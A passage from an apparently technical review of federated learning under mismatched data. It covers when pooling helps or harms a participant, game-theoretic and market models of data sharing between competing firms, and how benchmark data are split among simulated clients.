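For the southern firm at d = 1, e₀ is 0.01 and e₁ is 1.001, so the best weight is about 1%. That weight lowers the firm's error by 1%, while any weight above about 2% makes the error higher than if the firm trained alone. The firm cannot calculate the best weight exactly, because the weight depends on the unknown difference between the averages. Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether a real firm could achieve the lowest possible error.

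In this setting, the southern firm overtakes the northern firm if it estimates the southern average more accurately than the northern firm estimates the northern average. Even with the best weight, this happens only if d is below about 0.011 minutes, less than a second.

### Thresholds for joining a common model

Most federated methods give all participants one model, so no participant can choose its own weights. In the taxi example, the equivalent is for both firms to use the pooled average of all 1,100 rides. With own targets, the calculation gives one condition for both firms. Both gain if

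d² < 1/n₁ + 1/n₂,

and both lose if d² is larger. The threshold is again d = 0.105. It falls as either firm collects more data, because the firms then have less sampling error to remove. With the midpoint as a shared target, by contrast, the pooled average beats the isolated northern firm at every d.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a similar either-or result for models with many parameters. Suppose that m participants have N examples in total. Each participant has an ideal set of parameters for its own distribution. R² is the average squared distance between these ideal parameters and their overall mean, with more weight for participants that have more examples. Apart from constants, a participant's expected loss on its own distribution exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

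- 1/N + R² with FedAvg
- m/N with local training.

FedAvg reduces the sampling error from that of one dataset to that of all the datasets combined, but adds R² to the error. FedAvg is *minimax optimal* when R² is below a threshold of around m/N, which is one divided by the average number of examples per participant, and local training is minimax optimal above it. Minimax optimal means that no method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors.

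The theorem is accurate only up to constant factors, as the taxi example shows. If both firms had n rides, R² would be d²/4 and m/N would be 1/n, but pooling would start to do harm at exactly R² = 1/(2n), which is half the theorem's threshold.

Chen and colleagues assume a bounded, smooth loss that is also *strongly convex*, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses generally don't have this shape. The optimality result also requires participants to have similar amounts of data. The analysis compares the exact minimum of each training loss, so it leaves out client drift.

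A participant can use the result without knowing R². It can train one model alone and another collaboratively, test both on data like its own, and keep the better one. Chen and colleagues warn that these two simple methods may not be enough in practice, where constant factors matter. They also study FedProx, which trains a separate model for each participant but penalises each model for its distance from a common one. Their guarantee for FedProx is weaker than the best possible one at intermediate levels of mismatch, though they suspect the gap reflects a weakness in their proof. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2024) analyses a method with an adjustable setting that moves between local and collaborative training, and proves that its models reach the best possible rate. The paper measures error as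 the distance from each participant's ideal parameters.

### Which partners firms would choose

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, ask which groups of participants would agree to train together. In their motivating example, hospitals want to know how well a procedure works on their own patients. Each hospital's true value is a random draw from a common distribution with variance σ². The measurements within a hospital have an average variance of μₑ. If M hospitals with n patients each use one pooled estimate, the expected squared error for each hospital is

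μₑ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M.

A hospital that trains alone has an error of μₑ/n. Pooling lowers the error if n is less than μₑ/σ² and raises it if n is greater, however many hospitals take part.

In the paper's numerical examples, μₑ is 10 and σ² is 1, so the threshold is 10 patients. The table shows the errors for three hospitals. The figures for own targets come from the paper, and those for a shared target come from applying the same model to the case where all three hospitals need to estimate the average of their true values.

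| Patients per hospital | Own target: alone | Own target: all three together | Shared target: alone | Shared target: all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.13 |

With 25 patients each, hospitals with own targets double their error by pooling. Hospitals with a shared target reduce theirs to an eighth.

Hospitals of different sizes can also disagree about partners. Suppose two hospitals have 5 patients each and a third has 25. A small hospital has an error of 2.0 alone, 1.72 with the large hospital and 1.5 with the other small one. It does better with the small partner because a pooled estimate weights hospitals by their number of patients, so an estimate pooled with the large hospital mostly reflects the large hospital's value. The large hospital would like to join one small hospital, which would lower its error from 0.40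 to 0.39. But the small hospitals prefer each other, and in the only stable outcome they pair up and the large one stays alone.

These conflicts disappear if each hospital can choose a separate weight for every other hospital's estimate. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that each hospital then does best when all of them take part, since it can always give an unhelpful partner a tiny weight. In an example with three hospitals of 30 patients and one of 300, the small hospitals' error falls from 0.333 to 0.269 and the large one's from 0.0333 to 0.0325. When each hospital has its own target, this flexibility therefore makes collaboration safe, but the small hospitals are still far from overtaking the large one, with about eight times its error.

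### Mismatch and the decision to share

A smaller gain from collaboration need not change a firm's decision. In an appendix to their study of competing firms, Tsoy and Konstantinov let the two taxi firms have different true averages, drawn at random with variance σ². Each firm has an own target and combines the two samples in the best way for it. The squared error of firm i, whose partner is firm j, is then

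(2σ²nⱼ + 1) / (2σ²n₁n₂ + n₁ + n₂).

When σ² is zero, this equals 1/(n₁ + n₂), the error of a pooled sample. As σ² grows, it approaches 1/nᵢ, the error of a firm that trains alone. If one firm has 1,000 rides, the other has 100, and σ² is 0.5, the expected squared difference between their averages is 1. Collaborating then reduces the smaller firm's error by 1% and the larger firm's by 0.1%.

In their market model, where firms compete by choosing how much to supply, a firm profits from an exchange if twice its own gain in accuracy exceeds γ times its rival's gain. The number γ is 0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones. Increasing σ² shrinks both gains by the same factor, so σ² drops out of the comparison. Firm i profits if

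2nⱼ² > γnᵢ².

With identical products, a firm therefore wants a partner with at least 71% as much data as it has. The firm with 1,000 rides would reject the firm with 100 unless γ were below 0.02, whether or not their averages differed. A fixed cost of collaborating would change this, because the firms would be weighing a shrinking gain against a constant cost.

The cancellation also depends on each firm having its own target. If both firms instead needed to estimate the midpoint and exchanged their averages, the northern firm's error would fall by d²/4 − 0.00175 and the southern firm's by d²/4 + 0.00725. By the same profit rule, the northern firm would benefit from the exchange even with identical products if d were above about 0.21. When the target is shared, mismatch can therefore lead a firm to agree to an exchange it would otherwise refuse. Because the exchange is two-way, neither firm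 ends up ahead of the other.

### Predictions that feed into decisions

Firms often use predictions to choose between actions, and a prediction error matters only if it leads to a worse choice. In *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints*, Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel (2026) study this case by measuring *regret*, the difference between the cost of the chosen action and the lowest possible cost. For training, they use a substitute that is easier to minimise.

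Their main bound resembles the thresholds above. Let εⱼ be the sampling term for firm j's own data and ε the smaller sampling term for everyone's data together. Let Δⱼ be the largest gap, for any model of the chosen kind, between its average loss for firm j and its average loss for the whole group. The common model has the better guarantee for firm j if

Δⱼ < εⱼ − ε.

The penalty Δⱼ appears in the common model's bound because firm j has its own target. If the target were the mixture of all the firms' data, the same proof would move the penalty to the local model's bound. These are upper bounds, like the earlier ones, so comparing them cannot establish which model is better.

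Small differences in data can make Δⱼ large. For example, two firms might each need to buy electricity in one of two hours. One faces prices of 1 and 1.01, and the other faces 1.01 and 1. The prices are almost the same, but the best hour is different for each firm, so their training losses for the same prediction can be far apart. The bound can exaggerate the practical harm, since buying in the wrong hour costs only 0.01 more. When the available choices form a smoothly curved set, the best choice changes gradually with the prices, and Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel prove a tighter bound.

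They also tested the methods on 2025 prices from 19 zones of PJM, an electricity market that covers parts of the eastern United States. A buyer in each zone had to choose the cheapest hours of the next day, using a model that predicted prices from the weather and the day of the week. They assigned each buyer's demand arbitrarily. They trained the models on six months of data and used the other six to test the model for each zone on that zone's own prices and demand.

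Compared with local training, the common model reduced regret by 8.2% on average. Sixteen zones did better with it, but regret rose by 21% in the worst-affected zone. The researchers then mixed the predictions of the local and common models for each zone, using a weight chosen on held-out data. The average reduction rose to 10.0%, and the largest increase fell to 5.8%. The chosen weight was not always right. For the PEPCO zone, the local model did better on the held-out data, but the common model had lower regret in the test, 59.3 against 67.0.

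### When the target shares are unknown

When the target mixes the firms' distributions in unknown shares, *Agnostic Federated Learning* proposes choosing the model with the lowest loss on its worst possible mixture. If every mixture is possible, the worst case is one firm's distribution alone, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts.

In the taxi example, the isolated northern firm does worst when all rides are in the south, with a squared error of 1/n₁ + d², or 1.001 when d = 1. A southern firm that takes the plain average has an error of 0.253 whichever area the rides are in. It still overtakes the northern firm, but the northern firm's worst-case error is only about four times as large, compared with 91 times when both firms know that the target is the midpoint.

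The training method alternates between changing the model to reduce the loss for the current shares and raising the shares of the distributions on which the loss is high. Ordinary federated training instead fixes the shares by dataset size, which can leave the model with a higher loss on one firm's distribution. In one example from the paper, all inputs are identical. One firm's correct answer is always 1, while the other's is 0 or 1 equally often. With equal amounts of data, ordinary training learns to give the answer 1 a probability of ¾. Its loss on the second firm's distribution is 0.84, while a model that gives both answers a probability of ½ has a loss of 0.69 on either distribution. More data would not close this gap, because it comes from the weighting.

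Protecting against every mixture makes the guarantee depend on the smallest dataset. The sampling term in the paper's bound grows with the sum of λₖ²/mₖ over all firms, where λₖ is firm k's share of the target and mₖ is its number of examples. For the taxi firms with equal shares, this sum is 0.00275, the same as the receiving firm's squared error. If the target could consist entirely of southern rides, the sum would rise to 0.01. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the bound is loose when participants have only a few hundred examples each, as phones typically do, so it groups participants together.

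*Agnostic Federated Learning* reports results for each distribution separately in two experiments, so own and shared targets can be compared on real data. One experiment used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, treating 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 people without as separate sources. For people with doctorates, the model trained only on their data was the most accurate, at 73.6%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary pooled training and 71.5% for the agnostic method.

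Those results imply that, on a target with equal numbers from both groups, pooled training, the agnostic method and the model trained only on people without doctorates would each be about 75.9% accurate. The larger source would therefore have lost no accuracy by training alone. Its model already worked fairly well for people with doctorates, and the other source had few examples to add.

The other experiment trained language models on documents and conversations. The table gives their *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other two for a target with equal amounts of both kinds of text.

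| Training data | Documents | Conversations | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 84.0 | 615.8 | 227.4 |
| Conversations only | 1,138.8 | 61.0 | 263.6 |
| Both, ordinary pooled training | 97.0 | 62.5 | 77.9 |
| Both, agnostic method | 86.3 | 78.5 | 82.3 |

When each firm is judged on its own kind of data, its isolated model beats both collaborative models, but the isolated models do far worse when the firms are judged on an equal mixture of conversations and documents. On that mixture, a firm with only conversations would start with a perplexity of 263.6, behind a firm with only documents at 227.4 (lower is better). If it could also train on its partner's documents while the partner stayed isolated, its perplexity would fall to about 78 and it would overtake the partner.

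## Market models: what happens to revenue when the weaker firm becomes the better one

A firm that helps a rival can lose revenue even if its own model stays as good as before, because customers compare the two firms' models. Werner and colleagues study this effect in a *duopoly*, a market with two sellers, and use it to explain why a leading firm would refuse to share with a weaker one that gives nothing back.

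### Prices and revenue in the duopoly

The quality of a model is q = 1 − f, where f is the average of its losses on the two firms' datasets, so each dataset counts for half. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and a perfect model has a quality of 1. In the theory, quality is measured on the same records that the firms train on, so a firm with access to both datasets trains on exactly the data its model is judged on. The MNIST experiment measures quality on separate test images.

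Customers differ in how much they care about quality. A customer of type θ gains θq − p from buying a model of quality q at price p, and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each customer buys the better model, the weaker model or neither.

Let q_h and p_h be the quality and price of the better model, and q_l and p_l those of the weaker one. The market works as follows:

1. A customer with θ = (p_h − p_l)/(q_h − q_l) gains equally from either model. Customers with a higher θ buy the better one.
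2. A customer with θ = p_l/q_l gains nothing from the weaker model. Customers between this value and the previous one buy the weaker model, and those below it buy neither.
3. Each firm sets the price that maximises its revenue, which is its price times its number of customers, given the other firm's price.

Solving for the two prices gives

p_h = 2q_h(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l) and p_l = q_l(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l).

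The revenues are then

R_h = 4q_h²(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)² and R_l = q_l q_h(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)².

The total number of potential customers is set to 1, and the model leaves out costs.

Suppose the two firms' qualities are q_h = 0.8 and q_l = 0.5. The better firm charges 0.178, sells to 59% of potential customers and earns revenue of 0.105. The weaker firm charges 0.056, sells to 30% and earns 0.016. The remaining 11% buy nothing. At any pair of qualities, the better firm has twice as many customers as the weaker one and earns 4q_h/q_l times as much revenue. It therefore always earns more than four times as much, however small its lead.

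Both firms earn more when the better model improves, because the two products become less alike and the firms compete less on price. When the weaker model improves, the firm with the better model earns less. The weaker firm earns more only until its model's quality reaches 4/7 of the better model's. Beyond that point, it loses more from price competition than it gains from improving its product.

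### What each sharing arrangement pays

In the example, suppose that training on both datasets can raise a model's quality to 0.9, while a firm that receives nothing keeps its current quality. The table compares the possible arrangements. The last column shows customers' total gain (the value they get from the models minus what they pay), calculated from the same formulas.

| Who shares | Quality: initially stronger firm | Quality: initially weaker firm | Revenue: initially stronger firm | Revenue: initially weaker firm | Customers' gain |
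|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.016 | 0.250 |
| Only the stronger firm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.393 |
| Only the weaker firm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.019 | 0.257 |
| Both firms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |

If only the stronger firm shares, the weaker one overtakes it, and the former leader loses 91% of its revenue. The new leader gains 0.025, which is too little to compensate the former leader for its loss of 0.096.

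If only the weaker firm shares, both firms earn more. Customers gain less than 3%, because the leader's higher price offsets most of the improvement.

If both firms share fully, they sell identical models. Each can then win the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls to zero. Customers get two excellent models for free, but neither firm has a reason to take part. Werner and colleagues say a firm *defects* when it leaves an arrangement because its revenue has fallen.

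The weaker firm must also overtake the leader by a clear margin to benefit. If its quality rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its revenue drops from 0.016 to 0.009, and at 0.8 it earns nothing. Its revenue exceeds the original 0.016 only once its quality passes about 0.84. A little help from the leader would therefore hurt both firms.

Being overtaken can even raise the leader's revenue if the two firms were nearly equal beforehand. If the weaker firm starts at 0.79 instead of 0.5, competition leaves the leader with revenue of only 0.004. If the weaker firm then improves to 0.9, the former leader becomes the cheaper alternative and earns 0.009, about twice as much.

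The self-driving example falls between these cases. If we use failure rates as losses, the urban company starts with a quality of 0.89 and the rural company with 0.845. After learning from the urban company, the rural company reaches 0.955. The urban company's revenue falls by about two thirds, from 0.019 to 0.006.

### The negative revenue in the paper

Werner and colleagues report that the leader's revenue becomes negative when only the leader shares. This cannot happen in their model, because revenue is price times number of customers and they restrict prices to zero or above, so a firm that could not sell at a positive price would earn nothing.

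The formula for R_h applies only to the firm with the better model. The negative number comes from using it for the initially stronger firm after the ranking has reversed, when q_h is 0.8 and q_l is 0.9. The factor q_h − q_l is then negative, so the formula gives a price of −0.070 and a revenue of −0.048. The paper's results on how revenue changes with quality cover only the case q_l ≤ q_h.

Swapping the firms' roles once the weaker one moves ahead corrects this. As the rival's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the initially stronger firm's revenue falls from 0.105 to zero, when the qualities are equal, and then rises to 0.009. A follower can earn at most 1/48 of the leader's quality, or about 0.021 if the leader's model is perfect. A leader that earns more than 0.021 before the exchange will therefore always lose revenue if its rival overtakes it, so the paper is right that such a leader would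 defect.

### The defection-free algorithm

Werner and colleagues look for an arrangement in which the stronger firm also shares but neither firm's revenue ever falls. Their goal is the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard way of dividing the benefits of a deal between two parties. It chooses the qualities that maximise

(R_l − R_l⁰)(R_h − R_h⁰),

where R_l⁰ and R_h⁰ are the revenues without a deal. The product is zero if either firm gains nothing, so the solution gives both firms some benefit whenever that is possible. Because both revenues rise with the leader's quality, the leader always gets the best model that the combined data allow. The bargaining therefore only has to settle how good the weaker firm's model should be.

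The algorithm approaches this solution in rounds:

1. The stronger firm improves its model using its own data and gradients from the weaker firm.
2. The firms calculate the highest quality that the weaker model can have without reducing the stronger firm's revenue below its level in the previous round.
3. The weaker firm improves its model with the stronger firm's help, but only up to that limit. It makes no update if its model has already reached the quality set by the bargaining solution, or if the ratio of its quality to the leader's is above the bargaining ratio.

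Suppose the firms start with qualities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the best attainable quality is 0.9. If the stronger firm first improves to 0.81, the weaker one may rise to about 0.215. The bargaining solution is 0.9 for the stronger firm and about 0.27 for the weaker one. The stronger firm's revenue increases from 0.171 to 0.185, and the weaker firm's from 0.011 to 0.014.

The leader has to improve gradually, because each of its improvements allows the weaker firm to improve in the same round. Once the leader reaches its maximum, any further progress by the weaker firm would reduce the leader's revenue. One part of the convergence proof limits the leader's improvement to about 3% per round.

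When the firms start at their original qualities of 0.8 and 0.5, the algorithm does not improve the weaker firm's model. The bargaining solution would lower its quality to about 0.45, but the paper assumes that firms never make their models worse. The weaker firm therefore stays at 0.5 while the leader rises to 0.9, the same result as when only the weaker firm shares.

Starting points like this would be common, though Werner and colleagues describe them as trivial cases. Both firms' revenues fall once the weaker model passes 4/7 of the leader's quality, so the bargaining solution never goes beyond that ratio. When the firms' initial quality ratio is no higher than the bargaining ratio, the paper finds that the bargaining ratio is at most 0.43. In the driving example, the rural company already has 95% of the urban company's quality, so it would give help and receive none. When the algorithm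 does help the weaker firm, it keeps that firm far behind, so the firm cannot overtake the leader.

According to the paper, both firms also earn more with this algorithm than when only the weaker one shares. The formulas support this for the weaker firm but not for the leader. In the example that starts at 0.8 and 0.2, the leader earns 0.196 if only the weaker firm shares and 0.185 under the algorithm. The leader could earn more under the algorithm only if its model ended up better in that run, for instance because training went differently.

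The guarantees have other limits. The convergence proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks generally do not have, and Werner and colleagues checked several of its inequalities by plotting them. The weaker firm also receives the stronger firm's current weights during the calculation, so a dishonest weaker firm could sell a copy of the better model.

### The MNIST test

Werner and colleagues ran each arrangement on the MNIST digits using LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. Each firm had 1,000 images. Digits 0 to 5 made up 80% of the weaker firm's images and 20% of the stronger firm's.

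The paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of final accuracies. When only the stronger firm shared, the weaker firm's model overtook it. When only the weaker firm shared, both revenues rose. With full sharing, the two models reached the same quality and both revenues fell to zero. Under the defection-free algorithm, both models improved and both revenues rose.

The digits 0 to 5 make up 60.3% of the MNIST test set (6,031 of 10,000 images) and 50% of the firms' combined data. This mismatch is fairly small and probably has little effect on a network that can learn all ten digits.

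A bigger problem is that the weaker firm has the better dataset for this test. Its share of digits 0 to 5 is about 20 percentage points higher than the test set's, while the stronger firm's share is about 40 points lower. If the digits within each group are equally common, the stronger firm has only about 33 images of each digit from 0 to 5, and these digits make up most of the test. The weaker firm has about 50 images of each of its scarcest digits, 6 to 9.

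The stronger firm's initial lead thus comes entirely from its head start of ten passes of training. With enough training, the weaker firm might have overtaken it without any help. Repeating the experiment without sharing, or with the two datasets swapped, would show how much of the overtaking was due to the exchange. The receiving firm also learns from 2,000 images instead of 1,000, so its improvement may come partly from having more data and partly from better coverage.

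The experiment also matches the revenue formulas only loosely. The theory requires losses between 0 and 1, but the training used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so one minus its loss would be negative. The formulas make sense only if the loss is below 1 or if accuracy is the measure of quality.

### Models in which all firms have the same kind of data

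In the duopoly, mismatch affects revenue only by limiting how good an isolated firm's model can become, because the revenue formulas depend on the quality of the two firms' models and not on how that quality arose. Several other market models leave mismatch out and assume that all the firms' data come from one distribution, so a firm's quality depends only on how many examples it has.

Tsoy and Konstantinov use this assumption for their main results. Better models reduce a firm's costs, and the cost of producing one unit with n examples is

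a + b/n^β.

A smaller β means a harder learning task, where extra data stay useful for longer. When the firms' products compete, each firm will agree to a full exchange only if its partner holds more than a certain share of their combined data.

When firms compete by choosing how much to supply, their products are identical and β is 1, this threshold is 41%. This is the same as the earlier condition that a partner must have at least 71% as much data. The threshold falls to 40% for a harder task with β = ½, and to 33% if β stays at 1 but the products are only half as close substitutes.

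Firms that compete on price are more cautious. In the last case, their threshold is 35%, and it approaches 50% as the products become identical. At that limit, no exchange takes place, because the two firms cannot both have a partner with more than half of the combined data. Werner and colleagues reach the same result for a different reason, because full sharing in their model makes the products identical and removes all revenue.

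Tsoy and Konstantinov also let firms share only part of their data and use Nash bargaining to choose the amounts. The smaller firm always shares everything, while the amount the larger firm shares depends heavily on the difference in size. Suppose the larger taxi firm has 1,000 recorded rides, the products are identical, β is 1 and the gains from better models are small relative to the market. The larger firm then shares about 64% of its data if the smaller firm has 800 rides, but only about one ride if the smaller firm has 100. This resembles the defection-free algorithm, in which the weaker party also shares everything and the stronger party shares only what it loses little by sharing.

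Prices play no role in the model of Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*. They have in mind services such as hotel search, where the site does not set the price of the rooms. Customers are more likely to visit a firm with a more precise model, and more likely to buy once they are there. If P_i is firm i's precision, its profit is

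P_i × P_i^r / (sum of P_j^r over all firms + P_0).

The number r measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision, and P_0 is the pull of firms outside the arrangement.

We can apply this formula to the same qualities as before by treating them as precisions, with r = 1 and P_0 = 0. The table shows how each firm's revenue or profit would change compared with no sharing.

| Who shares | Price competition: initially stronger firm | Price competition: initially weaker firm | Quality competition: initially stronger firm | Quality competition: initially weaker firm |
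|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger firm | −91% | +151% | −24% | +148% |
| Only the weaker firm | +28% | +14% | +18% | −7% |
| Both firms, fully | −100% | −100% | −9% | +134% |
| Both firms, under an equal-gain contract | +12.5% | +12.5% | +12.5% | +12.5% |

A leader that is overtaken loses much less when firms do not compete on price, because two firms with good models can share the market without a price war. But in such a market the weaker firm loses if it helps the leader and gets nothing back, so it would reject the one-way arrangement that both firms would accept in the duopoly.

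The last row shows the solution Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose, an *equal-gain contract*, under which every firm's profit grows by the same percentage. In their model, this means raising every firm's precision by the same factor. The largest firm receives all the data, which raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example, and the weaker firm receives just enough to go from 0.5 to 0.5625. The ratio of their market shares stays the same, so neither firm overtakes the other.

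The same contract would work in the duopoly of Werner and colleagues, because multiplying both firms' qualities by the same factor multiplies both revenues by that factor. Both firms would earn slightly more than under the contract if only the weaker one shared, but customers would gain 0.257 instead of 0.281.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on booking records from the travel site Expedia. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from. They then divided 20,000 examples among two to ten hypothetical firms. The estimated profit gains ranged from 8% to 68% and were largest when the prediction task was hard and many firms of similar size took part.

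A firm that hid some of its data gained at most 0.04% when it was the only one to do so, and when two firms hid data, neither gained more than 1.4%.

All the training examples in this test came from the same random sample as the test data, so no firm had a gap in coverage that a partner could fill. The contract also measures a firm's contribution by its number of examples, although a small dataset of rural driving could be worth more to an urban company than a much larger set of city recordings. Colin-Mourre and colleagues list differences in the content of firms' data as a problem for future work.

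### Whether groups of firms stay together

In a market with three or more firms, some of them can leave an exchange and form their own. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines an exchange as stable if no group of firms can all do better by leaving it. This definition assumes that the firms left behind respond by sharing all their data with one another.

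The effect on revenue depends on how customers choose between firms. Suppose first that they all choose the best model and that firms with equally good models split the market. Then a stable exchange of data always exists. The proof requires only that a firm's performance changes continuously with the data it receives and never gets worse as it receives more. The result covers complementary data, but not firms whose records contradict each other or whose training method handles mismatched data badly.

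The stable exchange may not help the weaker firms much. If one of two firms has the better model from the start, it already has the entire market and will reject any exchange that lets its rival catch up or overtake it. Sharing nothing is then stable, and so is an exchange in which the weaker firm gives data but stays behind.

Now suppose customers respond smoothly, so that a slightly worse model still gets some of the market. A stable exchange may then fail to exist. Tang and colleagues give an example with three firms, in which performance equals the amount of data a firm receives from the others:

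1. Firms 1 and 2 exchange all their data and leave out firm 3. Each has half of the market.
2. Firm 3 offers all its data to firm 1 and asks for only a little in return.
3. Firm 1 accepts and leaves firm 2, which now receives nothing. Firm 1 gets almost the whole market, and firm 3 gets a small share instead of none.

If customers always chose the best model, firm 3 would still get no customers from this deal and would have no reason to offer it. When market shares are proportional to performance, full sharing among all three is not stable either. Each firm has a third of the market, but any two could leave and have half each. With many firms, leaving is less tempting because a group that leaves could raise every member's share by at most about 21%.

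Tang and colleagues show that stability returns if the firms in each group divide their revenue equally. A leader with a large market share then has little reason to join a weak partner, because it would have to give up half of their combined revenue.

Another simulation used records of California house prices to model firms with complementary data. Some firms had data on income and the age of houses, others on population and occupancy, and others on location. Each firm needed all three kinds to predict prices. With 12 firms and customers who always chose the best model, a simple search procedure found a stable exchange in all 30 cases based on the real data. It succeeded in 89% of 200 cases with randomly generated values.

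These firms lack different columns of the same table, whereas the driving companies lack different kinds of cases. Tang and colleagues also calculated performance from a formula fitted to the data instead of training a separate model for each possible exchange. The simulation therefore tests whether firms would stay together given certain performance gains, but it provides little evidence about the size of those gains.

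### Models with mismatched data

In *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Ke and Liu (2023) model customers much as Werner and colleagues do, but let each firm decide how much data to contribute to a joint model. Each firm then trains the joint model further on all its own data, so the final models can differ. The firms always make less profit when they compete than when each has its own market. Competition also makes the joint model worse if contributing data is expensive, but can improve it if contributing is cheap, because the firms then contribute more to stay competitive. Huang, Ke and Liu propose that the firms share revenue to encourage contributions.

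*Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024) studies label skew directly. An established firm first sells its model alone. A second firm then enters the market, and the two decide whether to train a joint model with FedAvg. Some customers prefer one firm for reasons other than model quality, such as loyalty or a service that suits them better, so firms with identical models can still charge a positive price.

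They trained image classifiers to find out how good the models would be. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when each firm had 5,000 images. The test data contain equal numbers of images from each class, so the firms have a shared target.

| Label skew | Established firm alone | New firm alone | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
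| Moderate | 53.4% | 49.3% | 67.0% |
| Strong | 39.2% | 48.2% | 57.4% |
| Extreme | 43.3% | 33.5% | 51.9% |

The joint model was better than either isolated model at every level of skew. Both firms received it, so neither overtook the other. If only the weaker firm had received it, that firm would have moved ahead in every row.

Complementary data explain only part of this advantage. Even without label skew, the joint model was 9.0 percentage points more accurate than the better of the two models trained alone, presumably because it learned from twice as many images. The difference was 13.5 points with moderate skew but only 8.6 with extreme skew, where client drift may have reduced the benefit. Each accuracy is an average over three runs, and the results varied considerably between them.

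With these accuracies in the market model, the firms chose to collaborate at every level of skew on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but not on HAM10000, a set of images of skin conditions. With 2,000 HAM10000 images for the established firm and 5,000 for the new one, their isolated models were 75.7% and 78.1% accurate respectively, and the joint model was 81.1% accurate. Collaborating would have given both firms a better model, but the improvement was too small to make up for the tougher competition.

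The prospect of a joint model also affected earlier prices. With strong skew on CIFAR-10, the established firm set its initial price so high that nobody bought its model. Customers then waited for the better joint model, which both firms could sell at a higher price.

*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) models payments between rivals with mismatched data. Its framework, CoCoGen+, lets each organisation add synthetic examples to its own data before federated training. An organisation gains when the joint model improves, but loses when close competitors that contribute less benefit from its contribution. It also pays to generate the synthetic data and train on it. Organisations whose models have a higher training loss compensate competitors whose models have a lower one. These payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside funding.

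Nguyen and colleagues simulated ten organisations, each with 50 to 150 real examples, on three image collections. Stronger competition led the organisations to generate less synthetic data, while more severe label skew led them to generate more. Both reduced their combined benefit. With moderate competition, the payments recovered between 28% and 35% of the benefit lost to competition. The researchers chose the strength of competition and the value of a better model as inputs, so these percentages are not estimates for a real industry.

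The framework represents mismatch only by the level of label skew, fitting a separate curve for each level to predict an organisation's loss from its number of examples. Two organisations with the same number of examples and the same level of skew have the same predicted loss, even if they lack different classes. Complementary data therefore have no special value in the framework. Every organisation also receives the same joint model, so none can overtake another.

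Synthetic data could weaken the case for a partner. In CoCoGen+, each organisation generates equal numbers of examples for every class, including those that are rare in its own data. If an urban driving company could generate realistic country roads, it could fill the gap in its data without a rural partner. But its generator would need to have already learned what country roads look like, which it could not do from the company's own recordings.

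## Controlled experiments: collaboration against isolated training on data split by design

The market models depend on how good each firm's model would be with and without a partner. To measure this, researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated participants, which they call *clients*, and train models on the pieces. They often also train a model on all the pieces together, which is called *pooled training*, to find out what the clients could achieve if they shared their raw data.

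A controlled experiment tests the overtaking claim directly only if it includes isolated training and gives every model the same test. The image experiments below include isolated training but test each client's model on that client's own kind of data. Still, some of their results can be used to calculate how the same models would do on a shared target. The language-model experiments give every model the same test.

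### Ways of splitting the data

The simplest way to split the data is to withhold whole classes from each client. In *Whom to Trust?*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2025) gave each of 15 clients images from only two of ten classes.

Researchers also draw the class shares at random from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. In the usual version, every class has the same parameter α. A small α makes most of the sets lopsided, and a large α makes the shares nearly equal. With ten classes, the chance that two random images from one client belong to the same class averages

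0.1 + 0.9/(10α + 1).

The chance that two images drawn at random from the same client belong to the same class is 55% at α = 0.1, 25% at α = 0.5 and 18% at α = 1, compared with 10% when all classes are equally common. A client with 70% cats, 20% trucks and 10% ships would be fairly typical at α = 0.1. At α = 1, a client's most common class still makes up 29% of its images on average, so Abourayya and colleagues are wrong to describe this setting as perfectly even.

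The same value of α can also mean different things in different papers. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Collaboration Dilemma in Low-Data Federated Learning via Transient Sparsity*, give a formula that multiplies α by each class's share of the whole dataset. With ten classes of equal size, this divides the parameter by ten and makes the split much more uneven.

Other splits change the inputs. DomainNet contains drawings, paintings and photographs of the same kinds of object, so each client can have one style. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026) rotates images by a different angle for each group of clients. In another of its splits, every client labels pictures as vehicles or animals, but some train on trucks and dogs and others on cars and cats. This resembles the driving example, because the correct answers never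 conflict and each client lacks some of the cases.

Finally, researchers can create concept shift by changing the labels. Brännvall had some clients label digits as odd or even while others labelled the same digits as below five or not. In a harsher version, all clients use the same ten labels but attach them to the classes in different random orders.

### How client drift affects the average

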